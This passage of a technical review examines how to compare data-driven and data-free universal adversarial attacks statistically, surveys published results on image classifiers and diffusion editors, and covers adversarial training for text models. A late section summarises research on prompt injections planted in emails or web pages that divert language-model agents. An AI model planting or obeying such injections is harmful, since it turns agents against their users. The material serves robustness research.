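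These figures also depend on what changes from run to run. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026), which attacks video models, reports standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.9 points on validation inputs over three seeds. It used the same data split each time, so these deviations don't include any effect of drawing new training examples. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), a study of universal attacks on an image-segmentation model, used five seeds, which also changed the selection of training and test images, and still found only small fluctuations.

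The starting pattern can also affect the fooling rate. In *Fast Feature Fool*, replacing the usual random start with a pattern made for a smaller network raised this rate on three larger networks by 2.3 to 2.5 points. A comparison would be unfair if only one method started from such a pattern.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend varying several sources of randomness together. Ideally, every run would repeat the whole experiment, including the tuning, but that takes a lot of computation. They found that randomising more of the other sources, without repeating the tuning, brought the estimate closer to this ideal with about a fiftieth of the computation. This supports drawing both new pictures and a new starting pattern for every run. Even then, the runs share one program and one set of pretrained models, which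 may be why their results vary by so much less than the 27 points that separated different groups' runs of the original algorithm.

### Treating attacked models as a sample

An attack's advantage can depend heavily on the attacked model. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the attacks RAP and SMI-FGRM, both made on ResNet-50, had almost the same average success rate over 13 models and defences (53.6% and 53.9%). But RAP was 12.7 points ahead on VGG-16 and 21.0 points behind on the defence HGD. A different selection of models could have made either attack look clearly better.

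If the claim is about models in general, the attacked models are a sample, and the experimenter should calculate one average difference between the two attacks for each model. Suppose the data-driven attack leads by 7, 5, 4 and 1 points on four models and trails by 2 on a fifth. The average lead is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. With only five models, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, however precisely the experimenter has measured each difference.

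More runs and more pictures can't remove this uncertainty. If the true advantage varies between models with standard deviation $\tau$, and the experimenter makes $m$ patterns with each method for each of $M$ models, the variance of the average difference is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{Mm}$$

when the test set is very large. With $\tau = 3$, $\sigma = 1.5$, $M = 5$ and $m = 5$, the terms are 1.8 and 0.18. Making ten times as many patterns would reduce only the 0.18. Testing ten models instead of five would halve both terms.

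*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of limit in rankings of language models that carry out tasks through supporting software. The rankings depended partly on which software the models used. Without a wider range of software, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability score by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The models should also come from different families, so that they count as separate evidence. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests attacks on 31 models in four groups, divided by architecture (convolutional or transformer-like) and by training (ordinary or meant to resist attacks). Averaging within each group before averaging across groups would stop the largest group from dominating the result.

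Even models with the same design can differ in robustness. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs on which a model provably can't be fooled by any small perturbation, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten training seeds. Fooling rates may vary much less, but the result is a reason to include several separately trained copies of at least one model.

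### Whether the advantage changes on new models

A data-driven attack might do better on new inputs but worse on new models. To test this, the experimenter calculates its advantage on the source model and its advantage on other models, then subtracts one from the other. Statisticians call this difference an interaction.

In Lee and colleagues' results, for example, when patterns were made on ResNet-152, the data-driven version of AT-UAP fooled that model on 91.5% of pictures, compared with 85.7% for the data-free PSP-UAP. On the other four models, AT-UAP averaged 67.3% and PSP-UAP averaged 77.7%. Calculated before rounding, AT-UAP's advantage was 5.9 points on ResNet-152 and −10.4 points on the others, an interaction of 16.2 points.

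Repeating the calculation for the other four source models gives interactions of 11.4 to 21.5 points. The average is 14.9, and treating the five source models as a sample gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 20. The interval is rough because each source model is also an attacked model for the others, and two of the five are VGG networks. The two methods also use different losses, so their interaction can't isolate the effect of real pictures, but it does show that a single overall average would have hidden a reversal.

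The analysis has to test the interaction, which is the difference between the advantage on the source model and the advantage on new models. Testing each advantage separately would not be enough. An advantage could be statistically significant on the source model but not on new ones even if the two were almost equal, because the second was estimated less precisely.

When the experiment has many models and runs, the experimenter can fit all the results together:

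$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 DN + u_k + w_k D + v_j + e$$

Here $y$ is the fooling rate of pattern $j$ on attacked model $k$. $D$ is 1 for a data-driven pattern and 0 for a data-free one, and $N$ is 1 when the attacked model is not the source. The advantage of data-driven patterns is $\beta_1$ on the source model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ on new models, so $\beta_3$ is the change in that advantage. The term $u_k$ allows some models to be easier to fool, $w_k$ allows the advantage to differ between models, $v_j$ covers variation between patterns, and $e$ is the remaining error.

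*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) uses a similar analysis for methods that predict survival times. It tests an interaction between the prediction method and the way of selecting a model, and gives each dataset its own baseline. For attacks, a separate baseline for each model would not be enough, because without $w_k$ the analysis would underestimate the uncertainty whenever the advantage itself differs between models.

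Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Suppose the data-driven and data-free rates are 95% and 90% on the source model, and 50% and 45% on a new one. The advantage is 5 points both times, so there is no interaction in percentage points. There is one in odds, because the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.1 to 1.2. The experimenter should choose the scale beforehand, and percentage points fit the claim as defined here. A complete reversal, like the one for ResNet-152, appears on either scale.

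### Many comparisons

The proposed design compares real pictures with three other input sources, using two losses, five source models and three test sets. That makes 90 comparisons on the source models alone. If the inputs made no difference, about 4.5 of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

The simplest protection against false positives is to name one main comparison before testing. A sensible choice is to compare real pictures with matched noise under the cosine loss, testing on held-out ImageNet pictures and averaging over the source models. The experimenter can then correct the other comparisons for multiple testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05 and three tests, each needs a p-value below 0.0167.

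Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but misses fewer real effects. For three tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. P-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030 would all pass under Holm's method, but only 0.004 would pass under Bonferroni.

Reporting only the best result also makes a method with more attempts seem better than an equally good method with fewer. If patterns vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five is on average 1.7 points better than a typical one. The study of deepfake detectors deliberately looks at the worst case, in which an attacker may use any detector except the target as the source. Such a score is fair only if both methods can choose from the same number of source models and patterns.

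To check the whole procedure, the experimenter can also compare a method with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same language model, which have no true difference between them. The experimenter could likewise divide ten adversarial patterns made by one method into two random groups of five. If independent repetitions of this comparison produce significant differences much more often than 5% of the time, the analysis underestimates the uncertainty.

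### Showing that two attacks are equally good

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To show equivalence, the experimenter uses the threshold set in advance, such as 3 points, as a margin, and tests whether the results rule out an advantage that large or larger for either the data-driven or the data-free method. Each direction is tested at the 5% significance level, and both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −3 and 3 points.

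With five patterns per method and a standard deviation of 1.5, this interval extends about 1.8 points either way. If the data-driven method leads by 0.5 points, the interval is −1.3 to 2.3 and the methods are equivalent within the margin. If it leads by 1.5 points, the interval is −0.3 to 3.3 and the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs each method needs. If the methods are truly equal and the experiment should have an 80% chance of showing it, the approximate number is

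$$m \geq \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\text{margin}^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1.5$, this gives 5 runs for a margin of 3 points, 10 for 2 points and 39 for 1 point. The adjustment for small samples adds one run in each case. In an earlier study of two training methods, two runs per method gave only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within the chosen margin, and an 80% chance would have required twelve.

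The same test can use each model as one data point. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two ways of reading information from a network's activations. It averages the difference between them over seeds for each of ten models, then checks whether the 90% interval for the mean of those ten differences lies within the margin. An experimenter comparing attacks could do the same with one averaged difference per attacked model.

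The equivalence margin has to be based on how large a difference would matter, not on the results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models used as graders, calculates the smallest margins that its data would satisfy, but treats them only as evidence against larger effects, not as proof of equivalence. If an attack comparison gave a 90% interval of −2 to 7 points, a margin of just over 7 chosen after seeing this interval would make the methods count as equivalent, even though the data-driven attack might be 6 points better.

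## What published comparisons found

None of the studies below meets every condition of the design above, but some change only the inputs, and others can be checked against independent results. Most of the work from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest because it used image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2017.

### Real pictures, noise or no pictures

In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They made patterns for six ImageNet networks with the same activation loss and settings, and varied only the inputs to which they added the pattern: nothing, noise matched to the brightness of the training data, or real training images. The table gives fooling rates on the 50,000 validation images, with each pattern tested on the network it was made for.

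| Network | Random pattern | Made with no pictures | Made with noise | Made with real pictures | Real minus noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 4.5 |
| VGG-F | 12.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 0.8 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 14.7 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 10.8 |
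| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 29.4 |
| **Average** | 10.3% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 81.3% | 12.1 |

Real pictures did best on every network, and noise always did better than nothing. If the six networks are treated as a sample, the advantage of real pictures over noise has a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because the two largest VGG networks are so similar in design that they hardly count as separate evidence.

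All three versions used the same 1,000 Pascal VOC pictures to decide when to stop, so stopping can't explain the differences. The real pictures came from the networks' own training set, which may explain part of the gain. The limited variety of the noise, all cropped from one large noise image, may also have contributed to the differences. The results include only one rate per network and version, but Lee and colleagues later measured standard deviations mostly below 2 points, which suggests that luck can't account for gaps of 10 points or more.

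The order was the same with a different loss. In the 2021 cosine-loss experiment described earlier, real pictures averaged 94.2% over five networks, the best jigsaw images 84.1%, and Gaussian noise 67.9%.

Mopuri and colleagues also compared their version that uses real pictures with the original data-driven algorithm, but the comparison appears to contain a copying error. Five of the six rates they list for the original match its results on the pictures used to make the patterns, and three of those five are listed under the wrong network. On validation pictures, the original averaged 84.3%, about 3 percentage points higher than their version with real pictures and 15 higher than their version with noise.

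Processing the attacked picture before it reaches the network can remove the advantage of patterns made from real pictures over those made from noise. On GoogLeNet, that advantage was 12.1 points with no processing and 10.2 after mild JPEG compression, but only 2.8 after stronger compression. After blurring with a Gaussian or a median filter, the noise-based pattern was 3 points ahead. Blurring and compression remove fine detail, so the patterns made from real pictures may depend more on it.

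Adding data can weaken an attack if the data is badly balanced. Mopuri and colleagues attacked four networks that label every pixel of a picture, and measured how far the labelled regions changed. On two of the four, attacks made from noise did more damage than attacks made from the full set of training pictures (59.0% against 44.8% in the clearer case). About 65% of the pixels in those pictures were background, so the search focused mostly on background. When the researchers kept only the 2,833 pictures with less than half background, attacks made from pictures did more damage than those made from noise on all four networks, by 3 to 21 points.

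### Photographs from another collection

The same 2018 work seems to show that an attacker needs pictures from the attacked model's training data. Mopuri and colleagues gave the original algorithm 10,000 pictures from Places-205, a collection of scenes, and made patterns for networks trained on ImageNet. The fooling rate on GoogLeNet was 28.2%, compared with 78.9% in the original study, which used ImageNet pictures. On CaffeNet it was 73.1%, compared with 93.3%. The mismatch also lowered the rate in the other direction, to 52.5% when ImageNet pictures were used against a GoogLeNet trained on Places-205.

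Patterns made with noise and the activation loss reached 71.4% on the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet and 83.4% on the Places-205 version. These results are the main support for Mopuri and colleagues' claim that data-free attacks are stronger when the attacker lacks the training data.

Weng and colleagues found almost the opposite in 2023. They made patterns from 20,000 ImageNet or COCO pictures and tested them on ImageNet validation pictures. With five of their six losses, the ImageNet patterns beat the COCO patterns on the source model by at most 2.5 points, and in one case the two tied. With the sixth, the margin loss, the gap was nearly 11 points. Patterns made with the same loss from the two collections looked alike. They concluded that universal perturbations are "more model-related and negligibly data-related".

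The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. ImageNet and COCO are both collections of ordinary photographs, full of edges, textures and objects against backgrounds. Since one can replace the other, the attacker doesn't need the model's training data. But every version of the experiment used photographs, so it didn't test whether the attack would work without them.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues reported both kinds of replacement in 2020, in the supplement to their study of how images and perturbations influence each other. They made patterns meant to make VGG19 label any picture "sea lion", and varied the pictures to which they added the pattern during the search.

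| Pictures used to make the pattern | Labels changed | Pictures labelled "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.8% | 74.8% |
| COCO | 92.7% | 72.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| Places365 | 92.8% | 74.9% |
| Plain white images | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.5% | 0.0% |

Swapping one collection of photographs for another changed the fooling rate by at most 0.3 points, while removing the photographs lowered it by more than 55 points. The results of Weng and colleagues are therefore compatible with the six-network comparison by Mopuri and colleagues.

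The patterns made on white images and on noise failed in different ways. VGG19 did label the white-image pattern "sea lion" when given it alone, but the effect disappeared when a photograph was added. It labelled the noise pattern "zebra", perhaps because of its stripes. Photographs apparently matter during the search because the pattern has to withstand the kind of interference they create, and photographs of almost anything will do. How much worse the results are without photographs depends on the loss. The later cosine loss got much better results from noise than this one did.

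Zhang, Benz and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on 76.4% of pictures, averaged over eight target labels, when they used pictures from Places365, a later version of Places-205, compared with 77.7% when they used ImageNet. The original algorithm's 28.2% therefore reflects a weakness of that algorithm more than of data-driven attacks in general.

One possible cause, suggested earlier for noise inputs, is that the original algorithm drops a picture as soon as its label changes. An ImageNet classifier may give no label a clear lead on a picture of a street or a kitchen, so the picture would contribute little to the search. The margin loss may similarly stop using pictures early. Consistent with this, when Weng and colleagues used the margin loss to produce one chosen label, each picture kept contributing until that label was ahead, and COCO did as well as ImageNet (78.4% and 78.1%). However, no experiment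 has isolated the cause.

The choice of image collection matters again when the attacker has very few images. The next table gives fooling rates on VGG16 for the method of Zhang, Benz and colleagues.

| Number of pictures | From ImageNet | From Places365 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.1% | 41.9% | 45.2 |
| 100 | 92.3% | 78.2% | 14.1 |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 92.8% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 93.6% | 92.8% | 0.7 |

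If the attacker drew a different ten pictures, the gap might change considerably. The trend is still plausible, because a thousand scenes probably contain most of the variety that a pattern needs to withstand, while ten may not.

The high rates for 100 ImageNet pictures agree with what Weng and colleagues found on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues reported a lower rate in 2025, 60.4% for plain averaged steps with 500 pictures, but that method seems to stall when it has few pictures. DM-UAP reached 92.3% with 500.

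Averages can also hide failures on particular tasks. On VGG19 with the target label "fig", the Places365 pattern produced that label on 24.3% of pictures and the ImageNet pattern on 74.4%. Their ordinary fooling rates, which count any change of label, were nearly equal (94.3% and 93.4%). An attacker who wants a specific mistake may therefore need better-suited pictures than one who wants any mistake.

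### Generators and directly optimised patterns

Weng and colleagues also trained generators with the same pictures, losses, budget and number of passes as they used for their directly optimised patterns. This removes the usual problem that generators are trained on far more data than the patterns. The table shows their results for attacks made from ImageNet pictures.

| Test | Direct pattern | Generator |
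|---|---|---|
| Source model, average of six losses | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Other models, made on ResNet-50, average of six losses | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Other models, made on VGG-19, average of six losses | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Other models, made on ResNet-50, cosine loss | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Other models, made on VGG-19, cosine loss | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Chosen label on the source model, average of three losses | 77.1% | 70.3% |

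Averaged over the losses, generators did somewhat better on new pictures and much better on new models when the source was ResNet-50. But these generators make a separate perturbation for each picture, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using a generator from the benefit of adapting to each picture.

Much of the generators' lead also comes from using losses that work poorly for direct patterns. With the activation loss and ResNet-50 as the source, the direct pattern fooled other models on only 35.1% of pictures, compared with 73.7% for the generator. With the cosine loss, which works best for direct patterns, the generator led by only 2 points for ResNet-50 and trailed by about 7 points for VGG-19.

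Direct patterns did better at producing a chosen label on the source model, even though the generators could adapt. Five passes over the pictures may have been too few to train the generators.

A 2020 comparison by Zhang, Benz and colleagues avoids the problem of adaptation because each attack applies a single pattern to all pictures. They used three target labels for which Poursaeed and colleagues had reported results on Inception-V3. Their direct patterns produced the chosen label on an average of 73.0% of pictures when made from ImageNet and 70.2% when made from COCO. The patterns from Poursaeed and colleagues' generator, also made from ImageNet, produced it on 66.5%. The losses and training procedures differ as well, so the 6.5-point gap doesn't measure the effect of using a generator. But the result is evidence against the idea that a generator automatically gives an attack an advantage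 on new inputs.

### New inputs and new models

The strongest published case for data-free attacks comes from Lee and colleagues (2025), who compared their data-free method, PSP-UAP, with data-driven attacks on five networks. The next table averages their results and adds those that Zhang and colleagues published the same year for DM-UAP and gradient aggregation. All the patterns have a budget of 10 and were tested on ImageNet validation images. "Transformations" means rotating, rescaling or shuffling the inputs during the search.

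| Attack | Real pictures | Transformations | Source model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient aggregation | Yes | No | 95.9% | 63.9% |
| AT-UAP with pictures | Yes | No | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| AT-UAP without pictures | No | No | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| TRM-UAP | No | No | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| PSP-UAP | No | Yes | 90.0% | 70.4% |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | No | 95.9% | 64.3% |
| DM-UAP | 500 | No | 92.3% | 59.4% |
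| Gradient aggregation, rerun | 500 | No | 77.9% | 47.8% |

Gradient aggregation, a data-driven attack, beats the data-free PSP-UAP by 6.0 points on the source model, where only the pictures are new. On other models, it does worse than PSP-UAP by 6.5 points.

PSP-UAP's lead doesn't show that doing without data helps an attack reach new models, because PSP-UAP was also the only one of these attacks to use transformations, a standard way to make attacks carry over to other models. TRM-UAP also works without data but uses no transformations, and it trails gradient aggregation by 4 points on other models. A fair test would add the same transformations to gradient aggregation and see whether PSP-UAP still led.

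Lee and colleagues report that transformations sometimes reduce success on the source model. Part of the 6-point deficit on that model may therefore come from using transformations to improve transfer to new models, rather than from having no photographs.

The two versions of AT-UAP are more closely matched, because both come from the same method and neither uses transformations. The version with real pictures was ahead on all five source models, by 6.9 points on average. On other models it was ahead by only 1.1 points on average, trailing by 11 when the source was AlexNet and leading by 12 when it was ResNet-152. Treating the five sources as a sample gives an interval of about −10 to 12.5 points for the lead on other models, so these results don't settle which version transfers better.

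In the 2018 experiments, which used the same loss throughout, patterns made with real pictures also worked better on new models. Mopuri and colleagues made patterns on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 and tested each on the other network and on a hybrid network, whose first layers apply a fixed mathematical transform instead of learned filters. The average fooling rate was 31.8% for patterns made with no pictures, 35.7% with noise and 44.5% with real pictures. Real pictures gave the highest rate in all four pairings.

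PSP-UAP still leads on new models when compared with DM-UAP, a stronger data-driven attack. Its lead ranges from 1.0 points (GoogLeNet) to 10.4 (AlexNet) across the source models and averages 6.1. But the numbers come from different groups. Gradient aggregation with 10,000 pictures averaged 63.9% on other models in the results that Lee and colleagues list and 61.2% when Zhang and colleagues reran it, so a few points could reflect differences in software or in the trained copies of the networks. DM-UAP also lacks transformations, so the original objection still applies.

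In the bottom rows of the table, the ranking on new inputs depends on how many pictures the attacker has. With 500, gradient aggregation falls 12 points behind PSP-UAP on the source model, mainly because of its low score on ResNet-152 (43.0% against 85.7%). An attacker with a few hundred pictures might therefore do better with PSP-UAP, which uses none of them, than with an ordinary method such as gradient aggregation. DM-UAP with the same 500 pictures stays ahead of PSP-UAP, but by 2.3 points, which is less than the 3-point threshold suggested earlier.

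### Patterns that block image editing

A controlled comparison from 2026 studied image generators instead of classifiers. Models such as Stable Diffusion can edit a photograph from a written instruction, and people can use them to fake pictures of others. The owner of a photograph can add a faint pattern before publishing it, so that later edits come out wrong. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* uses one pattern for all photographs, which makes the editing model respond as if the photograph showed something else, such as a tiger.

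One experiment compared two patterns made with the same loss, differing only in the inputs: artificial jigsaw images for one and 10,000 real pictures for the other. The experimenters made both patterns on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 10, and also tested them on InstructPix2Pix, a related model that follows editing instructions. These models don't output labels, so the experimenters measured how much each pattern changed the edited picture.

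| Measure | Stronger effect | Stable Diffusion 1.5, artificial | Stable Diffusion 1.5, real | InstructPix2Pix, artificial | InstructPix2Pix, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual difference between edits with and without the pattern | Higher | 0.557 | 0.585 | 0.464 | 0.514 |
| Structural similarity between edits with and without the pattern | Lower | 0.378 | 0.367 | 0.474 | 0.433 |
| Similarity of the edited picture to the original | Lower | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.752 | 0.731 |

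Patterns made from real pictures had a stronger effect on both models by these measures and by three others in the study. The size of the advantage is easiest to judge from the last row. Without any pattern, the similarity of the edited picture to the original was 0.744 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.810 on InstructPix2Pix. The pattern made from artificial images reduced this similarity about 92% as much as the one made from real pictures on the source model, but only about 73% as much on the other model. If anything, real pictures mattered more on the new model, the reverse of what one might expect from the PSP-UAP results.

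The averages cover ten random seeds for the editing process, so they don't show how much results would vary between separately made patterns. Results also vary with the choice of target. For the full method, which adds a second loss to suppress the original content, the perceptual difference on Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranged from 0.576 to 0.621 across five targets. That range is wider than the 0.028 gap between real and artificial inputs, although both of those patterns used the same target. The 500 test pictures also came from an image generator, so the comparison doesn't directly measure success on new photographs.

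The same study shows that a better loss can hide the value of data. It adapted three earlier protection methods to make universal patterns. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these reached a perceptual difference of 0.452 to 0.548, less than the new method achieved with jigsaw images. Comparing only complete attacks would therefore favor the data-free method, but the controlled experiment shows that it would have been even stronger with real pictures.

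### Newer and commercial models

Results on more recent classifiers are mixed. Lee and colleagues made data-free patterns on ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022. The PSP-UAP pattern fooled that network on 86.6% of pictures and the TRM-UAP pattern on 40.7%, so data-free attacks can still work on newer designs, but their success depends heavily on the method. The same PSP-UAP pattern fooled DeiT3, a vision transformer, on only 13.9%. Even a pattern made on DeiT3 itself barely worked, as described earlier. These tests included no data-driven attack, so they can't show whether using real pictures would have made the attack work on the transformer or whether the activation loss doesn't suit it.

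*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) tests data-driven patterns against large models pretrained on images of tissue. The patterns reduced accuracy on image patches not used to make them and worked on images from outside the original dataset. Making a pattern against several models at once improved its success on unseen models but weakened its peak effect. The success outside the original dataset fits the earlier finding that one collection of real images can often substitute for another, but it doesn't show how well a pattern made without tissue images would work.

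Researchers are also turning to closed commercial models that take both images and text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) studies attacks on these models. An attacker can't compute gradients on a closed model, so the pattern has to come from a source model whose parameters are available. Testing on a closed model can show which attack is more dangerous in practice, but it changes the model and the pictures at the same time. To separate the effects of these changes, an experimenter would have to run the same attack with and without real pictures and report its success on both the source model and the commercial one.

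## Whether the source matters when the examples are used for training

Developers make adversarial examples too, and train models on them so that the models learn to resist attacks. This is called adversarial training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give the standard objective for images:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\left(f(x_n+\delta_n;\, w),\, y_n\right)$$

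Here $w$ stands for the classifier's parameters. At each step, the developer looks for the perturbation of each picture that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The perturbations keep changing because the developer computes them against the latest version of the classifier. Stutz and colleagues train on half clean and half perturbed pictures.

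This is harder with text, because changing a single word can change the correct label. Developers often collect finished adversarial texts instead, written by people or generated by a program, and train the model on those.

The claim then takes a second form: that training on adversarial examples made from data protects a model against new attacks better than training on examples made from a model. If $A(M)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on new adversarial inputs, the quantity to estimate is

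$$T = E\left[A(M_{\text{data}})\right] - E\left[A(M_{\text{model}})\right]$$

For text, the closest match to examples made "from data" is attacks that people wrote, and to those made "from a model", attacks that a program generated. The two overlap, because many generators learn from human attacks. The sources can also rank differently on $T$ than on the fooling rate. For example, training a model on a thousand versions of one trick may teach it to resist only that trick, even if every version fooled it before training.

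### Imitating human attacks

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained generators to imitate human attacks on text classifiers. In their main task, a classifier reads two pieces of text and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had already paid people, in three rounds, to write examples that fooled such classifiers. In round 1, people attacked BERT-Large, a 2018 language model. In rounds 2 and 3, they attacked stronger models trained on earlier attacks.

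Sinha and colleagues trained BERT-Large on the 16,900 examples from round 1, then added generated attacks to the training data and tested the model on all three rounds. Neither the classifier nor the generators were trained on rounds 2 and 3. For the generators they used T5, a language model about as good at the task as BERT-Large, so that any gain would not come from a more capable model.

In direct imitation, T5 learns to generate the second text from the first text and the label. In steered imitation, a small classifier also shifts the choice of each new word towards the intended label. The steered generator mostly recombines phrases from human attacks. For example, it combined a claim that a county's population had grown from 2010 to 2016 with a description of a mountain resort, producing the claim that the mountain's population had grown over those years.

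The table gives the classifier's accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Added to the human attacks from round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word substitutions (TextFooler) | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Word substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Text from a generative adversarial network | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
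| Steered imitation of ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

A different generator gave the best result on each unseen round. Steered imitation raised accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2, and direct imitation raised it from 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3. The 43.4% figure is less certain, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so the classifier was no better than chance on these rounds before the extra training, and it was still wrong more than half the time afterward.

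The clearest evidence that the source matters comes from giving the same generator different texts to imitate. When it imitated human attacks instead of ordinary examples, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on round 2 and by 6 to 11 points on round 3.

Sinha and colleagues also conclude that training on attacks not modelled on human ones reduces robustness. All five such methods lowered accuracy on round 1, and four did on round 2, but on round 3 none did and one raised it by 4 points.

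The gains were much smaller in a second task, detecting hate speech. The measure was the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful message higher than a random harmless one. Steered imitation raised it from 0.77 to 0.79 on the last round of attacks, a gain of only about one standard error.

A generator also needs enough human attacks to learn from. When Sinha and colleagues fitted the direct-imitation generator to 1,024 human attacks and had it write 10,000 examples, accuracy on rounds 2 and 3 was 36.5% and 36.1%. When they fitted it to 200 human attacks, accuracy was 28.1% and 29.5%, no better than training without generated examples.

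These experiments add generated imitations to human attacks, so they show that the imitations are a useful supplement, but not that they could replace the human attacks.

### Successful attacks can be poor training material

An attack's success rate did not predict how useful it was for training. Among examples with correct labels, 98% of TextFooler's attacks fooled the classifier trained on round 1, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for steered imitation. But adding TextFooler's attacks to the training data made the classifier worse on two of the three rounds.

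Label quality was also a poor guide to which examples helped in training. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that 51% of TextFooler's labels were correct, compared with 78% for steered imitation and 39% for direct imitation. Random labels would be right about a third of the time, so it is surprising that direct imitation helped at all. They call for more work to explain this result.

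*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in language models that act as agents. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, web pages or other material to divert a model from its user's task. The researchers used two programs to generate attacks, trained models on the successful ones, and tested the models with three other kinds of attack.

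Against the model Qwen3-4B, one program's attacks succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and another's on 33%. After reinforcement learning on the more successful program's attacks, the strongest of the three test attacks still succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% after the same training on the other program's attacks. This was even though the more successful program supplied more examples (7,132 compared with 4,282).

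Across two models and two training methods, the more successful program produced the less robust model in three of four comparisons. But with only 40 test tasks, all but one of the four differences amount to one or two tasks each. He et al. suggest that both programs kept repeating a few strategies, so the models learned little from further successes.

### Human-written and generated questions

Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, compared human-written and generated examples more directly. Their models read a passage and pick out the words that answer a question. They had 87,599 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to fool earlier models. They trained a generator on the adversarial questions and 10,000 of the ordinary ones, then used it to generate hundreds of thousands of new questions.

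Some generated questions didn't match their intended answers, so Bartolo and colleagues had six question-answering models answer every generated question. They kept the intended answer if at least five models gave it, replaced it if at least two gave the same alternative, and otherwise dropped the question.

Models trained only on generated questions scored lower than those trained on human-written ones. Scores are F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions written to fool BERT, a model trained on the human-written questions scored 65.3, and one trained on 87,598 unfiltered generated questions scored 44.1. Training on 380,785 filtered questions raised the score to 58.7. On three sets of adversarial questions, the best model trained only on generated questions scored 2.2, 6.6 and 8.3 points lower than the model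 trained on human-written ones, despite having more than three times as many training questions.

Training on both generated and human-written questions worked best. Bartolo and colleagues trained one model on 314,811 generated questions and then on the human-written ones, and a second model on only the human-written ones. They randomly assigned new people to attack one of the two models. The attackers fooled the first model 8.8% of the time and the second 17.6% of the time.

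Training on another 1.5 million generated questions, based on new passages, hardly changed the scores on the existing adversarial tests. But the new attackers fooled the resulting model 12.3% of the time, more often than they fooled the model trained on fewer generated questions. Existing tests may therefore miss differences that new attacks reveal, although some of the gap could come from differences between the attackers.

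*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) compared real and artificial changes to the passages rather than the questions. The real changes came from Wikipedia's edit history, and the editors were not trying to fool a model. The artificial ones came from 13 methods that alter characters or words. Wu and colleagues retrained several models on each kind and tested them on real edits that had caused errors.

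Training on artificial changes often improved performance on real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. Training on real edits had mixed effects. For DistilBERT, the weakest model, it raised F1 on the edited passages from 47.6 to 51.9 but lowered it on the originals from 70.5 to 63.4. It lowered both scores for RoBERTa-large.

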